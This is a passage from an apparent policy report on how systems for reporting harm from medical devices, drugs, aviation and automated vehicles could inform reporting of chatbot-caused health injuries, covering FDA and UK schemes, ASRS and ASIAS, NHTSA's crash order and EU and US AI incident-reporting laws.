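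The manufacturer must then file its own report with the FDA within 30 calendar days, or within 5 work days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. It must also report any malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals don't have to report such malfunctions, so the manufacturer may not hear of one unless hospital staff choose to report it.

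| Reporter | Suspected device injury | Suspected drug injury |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, or doctor in an office practice | May report | May report |
| Hospital | Must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within 10 work days | May report |
| Manufacturer | Must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases | Must report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 calendar days |

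All of these reports can go through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme. Form 3500A is for mandatory reports, and Form 3500 is for voluntary reports from health professionals.

The manufacturer sees more of the report than the public does. The form calls for the patient's initials or a code instead of a name, but the HIPAA exception for FDA-regulated products lets the hospital include identifiable details when it answers the manufacturer's follow-up questions. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the agency removes trade secrets, the hospital's identification number, and personal information such as a date of birth before publication. The patient's age, sex, weight, race and ethnicity can stay if they don't reveal who the patient is.

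Federal rules also protect people who report. Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the injury. With narrow exceptions, neither the FDA nor the manufacturer may reveal the identity of a patient or voluntary reporter, even if someone demands it in a lawsuit. This protection covers reports about drugs, biological products and devices. If ChatGPT is not a device, a hospital's report to OpenAI would not have this protection.

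### Drug reports and the Yellow Card

If a new antibiotic had damaged the patient's liver instead, neither her doctor nor the hospital would have had to report it, though they must report certain reactions to vaccines. They could have sent a MedWatch form to the FDA or told the manufacturer, which would then have had 15 calendar days to report the reaction to the agency if it was serious and not listed on the drug's label. The manufacturer must file once it knows of a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. Initials or an age are enough to show that the patient is a real person, so the manufacturer doesn't need a name.

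Until 2026, the FDA kept drug reports in a database called FAERS and device reports in another called MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaced FAERS immediately and was due to take over device reports by the end of May. The old search page for device reports, FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, was still online in late July. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that reporting duties haven't changed, but that reports now appear in near real time instead of quarterly. The law firm warns companies that plaintiffs' lawyers will find it easier to search for patterns.

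The UK's equivalent is the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. Patients and health professionals can use it to report suspected harm from medicines, vaccines and devices. Reporting is voluntary for them but compulsory for manufacturers. The form asks for the patient's initials and age instead of a name. Reports go to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which can pass the case to the manufacturer without identifying the patient or the reporter.

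American hospitals report harm from devices directly to the manufacturer. In Britain, the regulator receives the report first, which would be an advantage for chatbot harms because the regulator could remove details that would lead a developer to the patient's account. But Britain's Yellow Card scheme covers software only if it is a medical device, so, like the FDA's system, it does not cover ChatGPT.

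### Finding a signal in the reports

With millions of reports, regulators need a way to decide which ones to examine first. One common method is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of a product's reports that mention a particular harm with the share for all other products. In this invented example, a regulator wants to know whether a new drug might cause psychosis.

| | Reports of psychosis | Reports of other harms | Total |
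|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 (a) | 380 (b) | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 (c) | 99,000 (d) | 100,000 |

The formula is:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Psychosis makes up 5% of the new drug's reports and 1% of the others, so the PRR is 5. In 2001 Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis proposed treating a result as a possible signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared value is at least 4. The chi-squared test checks whether the difference could easily be due to chance. The new drug's result easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 63.

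Passing the test is only a reason to look more closely. When Evans and colleagues applied it to 15 new drugs in the Yellow Card data, 70% of the signals were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation. Reports of psychosis in chatbot users would have a similar problem.

The PRR also can't show how often a drug causes psychosis, because the table doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. The 400 reports could come from 10,000 patients or a million. If a news story about headaches prompted another 400 reports, psychosis would fall to 2.5% of the total and the PRR would halve, even though the drug was no safer. The FDA also warns that its data contain duplicates and that nobody has verified the reports.

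The PRR would be hard to use at first in a new database of chatbot harms. If most of the early reports came from psychiatric wards, psychosis would make up a large share of the reports on every product. If nearly all of them named ChatGPT, there would be few reports on other chatbots to compare it with. The first useful signals would more likely come from people reading the reports and noticing that two patients had received the same bad advice.

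### How much goes unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir. They collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reported drug reactions with the number researchers found by other means, such as closer monitoring of patients. Across the studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The median was similar, at 95%, in five hospital studies of more serious reactions.

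Many injuries never reach the hospital's own incident system. For a 2012 report by the HHS inspector general, reviewers looked for harm in Medicare patients' records, and the hospitals said their systems had captured 14% of the events the reviewers found. Staff often hadn't thought of the missed events as something to report. A 2025 follow-up found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm.

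The evidence on devices is older. In 1986 the GAO estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Four years later Congress required hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries, so the estimate is a poor guide to reporting today.

In the earlier example of 20 psychiatric sites, a regulator would hear about roughly one of the 20 patients with delusions if clinicians reported chatbot harms at the median rate for drugs. The reporting rate could be lower for chatbots, because doctors usually know which drugs a patient takes but may not know that the patient uses a chatbot.

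Compulsory reports can still arrive late. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of more than 4.4 million reports that device makers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71.0% within 30 days and 13.6% later, and the other 15.5% had missing or invalid information. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

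Some reports also contain very little information. The FDA used to let certain companies summarise many incidents in one quarterly spreadsheet. According to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), it announced the end of that programme in 2019 but kept granting exemptions that it didn't make public. Researchers found that 38% of these summary reports gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. Another 11% were wrongly presented as describing a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

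According to RAPS, more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers. A company therefore usually writes the official account of what its own product did, an arrangement that DeVerna and colleagues distrust for chatbots.

### Reports about AI-enabled devices

The FDA's device database already contains reports on products that use AI, though few of these products resemble ChatGPT. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied 823 such devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The article states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but in its own table the four largest product types account for only 82%.

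A product can have many reports without being dangerous. The glucose monitor's maker may have been more diligent about reporting, and some of its reports described user mistakes such as an expired test strip. Both deaths in the dataset were reported for this monitor, but according to those reports, neither had been linked to it. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

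Reports on AI devices were also less complete than reports on devices in general. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 21.9%, and 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43%. Manufacturers sometimes asked the user for more information but got no answer.

Babic and colleagues argue that some AI faults can't appear in a report about one patient. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. The device greatly overestimates the risk, but no single result proves this, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Reviewers would have to compare predictions with outcomes across the whole group. A chatbot that reassures slightly too many people about chest pain would be just as hard to detect from individual cases, whereas advice to refuse an antipsychotic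 is visible in a single transcript.

Companies often recall a device without any prior report about it. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled by August 2024. Only 14 of the 43 had any report in MAUDE. For 22, the researchers found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries. They matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports or notices, but manufacturers probably discovered many of the faults in other ways.

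Even a sharp rise in reports can be hard to interpret. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and has received at least 100 since. Its current owner told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. To determine whether the AI contributed to injuries, investigators would need to know how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, and what the software did in each reported case.

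These reports matter more because other evidence is scarce. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for only three of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025.

### Patient safety organisations

Hospitals may hesitate to write down their own mistakes if a patient's lawyer can later obtain the document. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 therefore lets them report in confidence to a patient safety organisation (PSO), a body the government has listed for this purpose. A PSO collects reports from several hospitals, looks for common causes and advises its members. ECRI says the PSO it runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has gathered more than 8 million reports.

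The Act gives these reports, and the analysis that goes with them, a legal privilege. Courts generally can't admit them as evidence or order a hospital or PSO to hand them over, with exceptions for some criminal cases. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, and a hospital can't use it to avoid a report that another law requires. The hospital with the faulty infusion pump could discuss the incident with its PSO, but it would still have to tell the manufacturer.

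The Act and its regulations also restrict who else may receive the protected material:

- **The FDA or a manufacturer:** a hospital may disclose it to the FDA, or to a company that must report to the FDA, if it concerns the quality, safety or effectiveness of an FDA-regulated product.
- **Anyone the providers authorise:** the hospital, and every other provider that the material identifies, must agree in writing.
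- **Anyone, in non-identifiable form:** the material must not identify patients, providers or the staff who reported. It loses its privilege once it has left in this form.

An AI developer outside FDA regulation can't use the first of these routes. It could receive an identifiable report under the second, but the Act doesn't override HIPAA, so the hospital would normally also need the patient's authorisation. In the bromide case, OpenAI could therefore receive the PSO's file only with signatures from both the providers and the patient. The hospital could avoid needing the providers' signatures by preparing a separate factual report from the medical record, outside the PSO system, and asking the patient to authorise its release.

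A PSO would be more useful to a developer as a source of warnings. If four hospitals reported that the same AI scribe had turned "fifteen" into "fifty", the PSO could tell the supplier about the error without naming any hospital or patient. It could report a pattern in chatbot advice the same way, but a single chatbot case would be much harder to make non-identifiable.

### New channels for AI errors

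In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. RUAIH advises hospitals to treat an unsafe recommendation, a biased output or a sharp drop in performance after an update like any other patient safety event, by recording it internally and, where appropriate, sending de-identified details to a patient safety organization (PSO) or another independent body. If the tool is a medical device, RUAIH advises hospitals to report the event through the FDA's system as well.

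The guidance recommends that this reporting be voluntary and "blinded", so that other hospitals can learn from an event without knowing where it happened. The Joint Commission and CHAI argue that compulsory reporting could burden hospitals and hold back innovation. But the studies of drug reactions suggest that voluntary reporting may miss many events, since most doctors don't report when they don't have to. Blinding also makes it harder to find the cause of an error, because the supplier may need to ask the hospital how it had set up the software, and the independent body would have to pass questions back and forth. The guidance separately tells hospitals to report errors to their suppliers, which would solve this problem for tools that hospitals deploy.

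ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 ECRI extended it to AI errors. ECRI's staff investigate each report, including reports of errors caught before they reached a patient, and tell the sender what they found. If they conclude that a device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to fix the problem, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. The network is separate from ECRI's PSO, so what hospitals send it may not be privileged.

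The network probably doesn't cover chatbots that patients use at home. In its announcement, ECRI mentions personal chatbots as one of the ways people now use AI in health care, but it asks for reports about tools "used in patient care" and unsafe behaviour in clinical or operational use. The Joint Commission guidance is similarly limited to tools that health care organisations use. Nothing in ECRI's announcement forbids a doctor from sending it a case like the bromide poisoning, but ECRI hasn't promised to investigate such cases or contact the chatbot's developer. It doesn't appear to have published any findings from the AI reports so far.

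### What could carry over to chatbots

The most useful part of the device system is that every report has a definite recipient. A manufacturer that receives a report about another company's device must forward it to the FDA, so the report isn't lost if a hospital names the wrong manufacturer. A similar rule for AI would help when a patient names an app but the fault is in a model supplied by another company. The rule would also require a public body with authority over both companies.

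A standard form would be easy to copy. Regulators in many countries already describe device problems with shared codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which include a category for software. An IMDRF guide (2026) has a worked example of AI software failing on a chest X-ray. Codes for chatbots would have to describe the failure as well as the injury, since "poisoning" alone wouldn't connect a man who ate bromide with someone who took the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

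Feedback like ECRI's could make people more willing to report. A psychiatrist who hears that a developer reproduced the fault and fixed it has a reason to fill in the form next time. Developers could provide such feedback without revealing anything about other patients.

The forms are worse at recording which version of a product the patient used. The public device database has fields for the model and lot number but no separate field for the software version. This is already a problem for hospital AI. *From model failure to system harm* reports that 44.9% of the radiology devices in one analysis had received version updates. The problem would be worse for consumer chatbots, which developers can change without the user noticing.

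A chatbot also gives different users different answers. If a batch of pumps has a faulty valve, the manufacturer can examine one pump and learn about the rest. But failing to reproduce a chatbot's reply to one patient is no reason to dismiss the report. Sending the developer the whole conversation is the closest equivalent to returning a broken pump, but the conversation may reveal far more about the patient's life than a pump would.

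## How aviation and road transport share safety data

Medical reporting systems mostly record harm that has happened. Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody, and the agency that receives these reports has no power to punish the people who send them.

This arrangement grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that this airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. A hospital that has treated one patient for bromism is in much the same position.

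### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It asked the space agency NASA to run the system, expecting that people would report more if the regulator didn't handle the reports. NASA began work in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it processes a report:

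1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes what happened, online or on paper.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. Analysts select some reports for full analysis and may phone the reporter to clarify details.
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped as proof of filing, and removes all other identifying details.
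5. After a final check, the coded record and its narrative enter a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but many recipients do. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

NASA received 106,087 aviation reports in 2023 and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, with a total of over 2.3 million since 1976. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 85% of them from their own reporting systems. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report. Hospitals could similarly forward chatbot cases from their incident systems if they had a legal basis for including the patient's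 details.

A pilot who reports a mistake gets limited protection in return. The FAA can't use the report to penalise anyone, and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) adds that it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence for the violation if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
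- The person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that a violation occurred, and it can investigate if it learns of the event from another source.

ASRS excludes accidents and crimes. NASA forwards reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, without removing the names. This exclusion matters for chatbots because nearly every case that reaches a hospital is the equivalent of an accident. The equivalent of an ASRS report would come from someone who asked a pharmacist about sodium bromide before eating any. That person would have no reason to go to hospital, so a system that relied on hospitals would not record most near misses.

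ASRS reports also have known biases. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency doesn't verify the reports. The FAA warns in its guidance that some people report mainly to reduce their own blame, although this is becoming less common. It also warns that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft fell in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Many people never report. In February 2026 NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots but only 260 from mechanics, which doesn't show that mechanics see fewer problems. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

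### Pooling airline data through ASIAS

Aircraft record far more than their crews report. Since 2007, US airlines have pooled some of these recordings through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. According to a report to Congress (FAA, 2020), the airlines would not share sensitive data until rules were in place to protect it. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data as a trusted third party.

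Airlines contribute flight-recorder data and their employees' safety reports. The FAA adds radar tracks and reports from air traffic controllers. MITRE can combine these sources to reconstruct a flight from take-off to landing, after removing details such as the aircraft's tail number. Analysts may be able to see that an aircraft approached the runway too fast and read the pilot's explanation, without learning which airline was involved.

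An airline can compare its safety record with an anonymous average for other airlines, but it can't see a competitor's data. A board of FAA and industry representatives must authorise studies. Members agree to use the data only to find and fix systemic problems, never to punish anyone.

The programme gained its members' trust gradually. Flight Safety Foundation describes an early version in which analysts queried de-identified data across private servers, much as researchers do in a federated analysis. Members did not agree to combine records of individual flights until 2015. According to ASIAS, seven airlines joined in 2007 and more than 220 operators have now joined. By 2020 analysts had access to over 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports.

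It is hard to say how many accidents this has prevented. In 2014 a joint government and industry team adopted its first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data rather than in response to an accident. Analysis of collision risks at Denver led to a redesigned approach path in 2022. The rate of fatal airline accidents had already fallen by 83% when ASIAS began in 2007, so that fall, which the programme's published history also mentions, is not evidence that ASIAS works.

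AI developers could copy this arrangement without any hospital records. They could agree on what counts as discouraging someone from taking prescribed medication, for example, and tell an intermediary how often their models did it. Each company would learn whether its model did this more often than average, but not whether any patients had stopped taking their medicine.

### Linking carmakers' records to crash reports

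The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) comes closer to linking manufacturers' product records with reports of harm. MITRE also operates this partnership, on behalf of the carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The carmakers supply records of the safety features fitted to each vehicle, NHTSA supplies police crash reports from the states, and MITRE matches them by vehicle identification number. Carmakers can't see one another's data, and the published results combine all the companies.

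A PARTS study released in January 2025 covered about 98 million vehicles. It found that automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Neither a carmaker's equipment records nor police crash reports, which don't list each car's features, would have been enough on their own to calculate these reductions.

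A similar study of chatbots could test whether a new model version led to fewer injuries than the old one. But it would be much harder, because hospital records and chatbot accounts share no identifier like a vehicle identification number, and matching them could disclose a patient's diagnosis.

### Independent accident investigation

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it can recommend changes but can't require them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, killing 67 people. The NTSB's investigation of the collision shows why investigators need evidence from both sides of an exchange.

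About two minutes before the collision, a controller told the helicopter crew that an airliner was circling to land on another runway. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testified that the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording because of poor radio reception. The controller later told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. If investigators had only the controller's words, they might have concluded that the crew ignored a clear instruction. A chat log alone can mislead people investigating AI-caused harm in the same way.

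US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio to the public, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. Litigants can use the Board's factual findings as evidence in a suit for damages, but not its conclusions about cause. An investigator of chatbot harms could work under similar rules, reading a whole conversation but publishing only the relevant exchange. Patients would probably need stronger protection than pilots, because a transcript could reveal their illness as well as their identity.

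The Potomac investigation also showed the limits of collecting data. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the available data already showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. The FAA didn't analyse the data sufficiently, act in time or follow recommendations from local controllers. The Army had no programme for monitoring helicopter flight data near major airports and took little part in safety reporting. A shared database of chatbot harms could similarly fail if nobody had a duty to act on it or if an important developer didn't take part.

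### The standing order on automated driving crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its standing general order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The third amendment replaced the second on 16 June 2025, according to a later NHTSA filing. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the third amendment kept the order's basic structure but made several duties much lighter. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report a serious crash after learning of it. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

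| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an airbag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |

NHTSA publishes the reports after removing personal information. Companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating under the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative of the crash. In a chatbot case, outsiders would most need similar facts, namely the model version, whether the company allowed that use, and the model's responses to the patient.

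In 2025 Tesla was using this option to withhold its crash narratives, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, let NHTSA publish its own. The Washington Post sued for more of NHTSA's crash data, and Tesla asked the court to keep the data secret, arguing that competitors could use it. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but without the narrative a reader can't tell whether a car caused a crash or was hit by another driver at a red light.

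The counts are also hard to compare. NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, and it has been working with them to correct the errors. The reports don't include the total distance each company's vehicles drove, so a company with a large fleet can report more crashes even if its vehicles are safer. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. AI developers would face the same problem, since a company that searches its conversations more thoroughly would find more harms to report.

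### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

A crash happens at a known moment, damages something and usually leaves a recording, so NHTSA can ask what the system was doing in the previous 30 seconds. A fixed window like this would not work for chatbots, because the harm can develop slowly. The man with bromism ate sodium bromide for three months, and the London patient talked to ChatGPT for a week as he became manic. A reporting rule for chatbots would have to start from an event that a hospital can date, such as a diagnosis, and let investigators review the conversations from the beginning.

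A reporting deadline would have to start when a clinician first suspected a link between a chatbot's advice and a patient's illness. Pilots have 10 days to report a mistake. If the same deadline had started with ChatGPT's answer to the man with bromism, it would have passed long before anyone knew that he had consulted the chatbot.

Reports of AI harm also need to protect different people than aviation reports do. A pilot who writes to NASA is usually describing their own work, so removing the crew's names provides most of the protection needed. When a doctor reports harm from a chatbot, removing the doctor's name does not protect the patient described in the report, who never chose to be part of a safety system and may not know the report exists.

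NASA's practice of destroying the original report protects people well, but it would make it impossible to find the original conversation. An intermediary for chatbot reports would have to ask the hospital all its questions, and perhaps ask the patient for permission to contact the developer, before it destroyed anything. It might also need to keep a code for each case so that it could recognise the same patient in a report from a second hospital.

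Protection from penalties would also do little to encourage reports about consumer chatbots. The doctors who treated the man with bromism had made no mistake, so they had nothing to fear from a regulator. A short form and feedback would matter more to them. The ASRS approach fits tools that hospitals deploy much better. A doctor who signed a note in which an AI scribe had turned "fifteen" into "fifty" made a mistake, and might report it only if the hospital promised not to punish honest errors. Engineers who notice a fault in their own company's model might need a similar promise.

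### What researchers want AI to copy

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws heavily on transport. The paper, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes three kinds of reporting to independent bodies: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It also calls for an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, as the NTSB investigates crashes, and suggests recording technical data automatically.

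They consider voluntary reporting alone inadequate. For example, they cite NHTSA's investigation of 42 crashes probably involving driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, compared with the 522 crashes involving automated systems that it recorded in less than two years after the standing order began. The order probably revealed many crashes that NHTSA would otherwise have missed. But the figures exaggerate its effect, because they compare investigations with reports, and more cars had these systems by the later period.

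In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also favour a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, but they would start with a much smaller mandatory part, requiring developers to report only a narrow set of very severe events. Users and other companies could report the rest voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues argue that broad duties can flood an agency with poor reports and discourage honest ones. Under their plan, "serious psychological harm" would probably be too vague a category to start with, while "a death after the model gave instructions for self-harm" might be narrow enough. The bromide case might not qualify under either, which is a good reason to accept voluntary reports from the beginning.

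The two proposals also differ on who should run the system. Dixon and Frase want one national framework with minimum requirements for every sector, because they blame separate state rules for the inconsistent data on medical errors. Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing systems where possible, sending reports of AI medical device failures to the FDA and reports of aviation failures to ASRS. That would be quicker, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to any one sector, so their plan would still need a central office to receive cases like the bromide poisoning.

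Both proposals make reporting safer for companies or individuals, but Gailmard and colleagues emphasize legal protection more. They suggest shielding companies that report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent, and they list ASRS as a system that protects reporters from civil liability as well as from the FAA. However, the FAA's guidance promises only limited relief from its penalties. Copying ASRS exactly would therefore do little for an AI developer that mainly fears a lawsuit from a patient's family. Broader legal protection might lead to more reports, but it could also make it harder for that family to get compensation.

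Experts advising California on frontier AI policy reached similar conclusions in 2025, recommending mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users and a narrow definition of harm that regulators could widen later. They also suggested that a developer might earn an exemption from some mandatory reporting by testing its model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary. The exemption would reward careful companies, but it is risky because such testing can miss a harm, as it did with the GPT‑4o update.

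None of these proposals gives hospitals a specific duty to report harm from a chatbot that a patient used at home. Dixon and Frase accept that the information in a report will have to vary by sector because of privacy rules, and they leave what to collect and how to share it to later work.

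## What AI laws require developers to report

The EU and California already require some AI developers to report harm or safety failures to a public body, and New York will do so from 2027. Legislators wrote most of these rules for regulated products or catastrophes, so only one of them is well suited to an ordinary injury involving a chatbot.

| Law | Does it cover injury to one patient? | Who reports | To whom | Can a hospital contribute evidence? |
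|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, for high-risk systems that aren't medical devices | The company that supplies the system | A national authority | Yes; a hospital that uses the system will have to |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, if the harm is serious | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Yes, voluntarily |
| California SB 243 | No | Operators of companion chatbots | Office of Suicide Prevention | No |
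| California SB 53 | Almost never | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Only on a "critical safety incident" |
| New York RAISE Act | Almost never | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Unclear |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system, meaning the company that supplies it, to report serious incidents if the Act classes the system as high-risk. The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to the death of even one person or serious harm to their health. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, draft guidance on the article counts it as a serious incident when a doctor acts on a wrong AI analysis and the patient is harmed as a result.

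The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report within 15 days, or 10 if someone died. This period can start when the hospital becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider hasn't heard of it. The provider can send an incomplete report first and must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule for chatbots would be useful, since a developer that replaces a faulty model may also remove the best evidence of what went wrong.

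Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, requires little reporting for most of the cases a hospital will see. If the AI is a medical device, the article requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes robot-assisted surgery, CV sorting and credit scoring among its high-risk examples. The Act itself also lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but not chatbots that answer the public's health questions. An ambient scribe that only transcribes is probably not high-risk either.

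Article 73 is probably in force but not yet applicable to any system. *Article 113*, as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended it in July 2026, applies the Act in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 73 appears to fall under that date. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The hospital's duty to tell the provider and the authority about an incident follows the same timetable as those rules.

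According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow national preparations made compliance harder than expected. The Act's deadline for the guidance was 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), and no final version appears to have followed. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry had criticised the definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

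### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 fits a consumer chatbot much better. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the duty, which requires developers to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition of a serious incident is the same as for Article 73, so serious injury to one patient can be enough to trigger the duty.

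A voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. A developer that has signed it should send its first report within:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health, or to fundamental rights, property or the environment

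The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that its model caused the harm. The code also commits the developer to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to help users and other third parties report incidents to the developer or the AI Office. A hospital is one of these third parties, but the code doesn't require the developer to share its findings with the hospital.

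A hospital's report could still have a large effect, because the developer's deadline starts when it learns that its model was involved. If the bromide poisoning happened in Europe today, the doctors could tell OpenAI which product the man used, what it advised and how he was harmed, without naming him. That might be enough to start the company's 15-day deadline for reporting. OpenAI could respond that ChatGPT gave a passable answer about chemistry and the man misused it, and it is unclear whether such a case would count as an incident.

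The European Commission published its reporting form for these models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company already facing lawsuits, but a plaintiff might still be able to obtain the report.

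Hospitals may get little information back when they share evidence. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. A doctor who reported one case might never learn that three other hospitals had reported the same advice.

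### Crisis referrals in California

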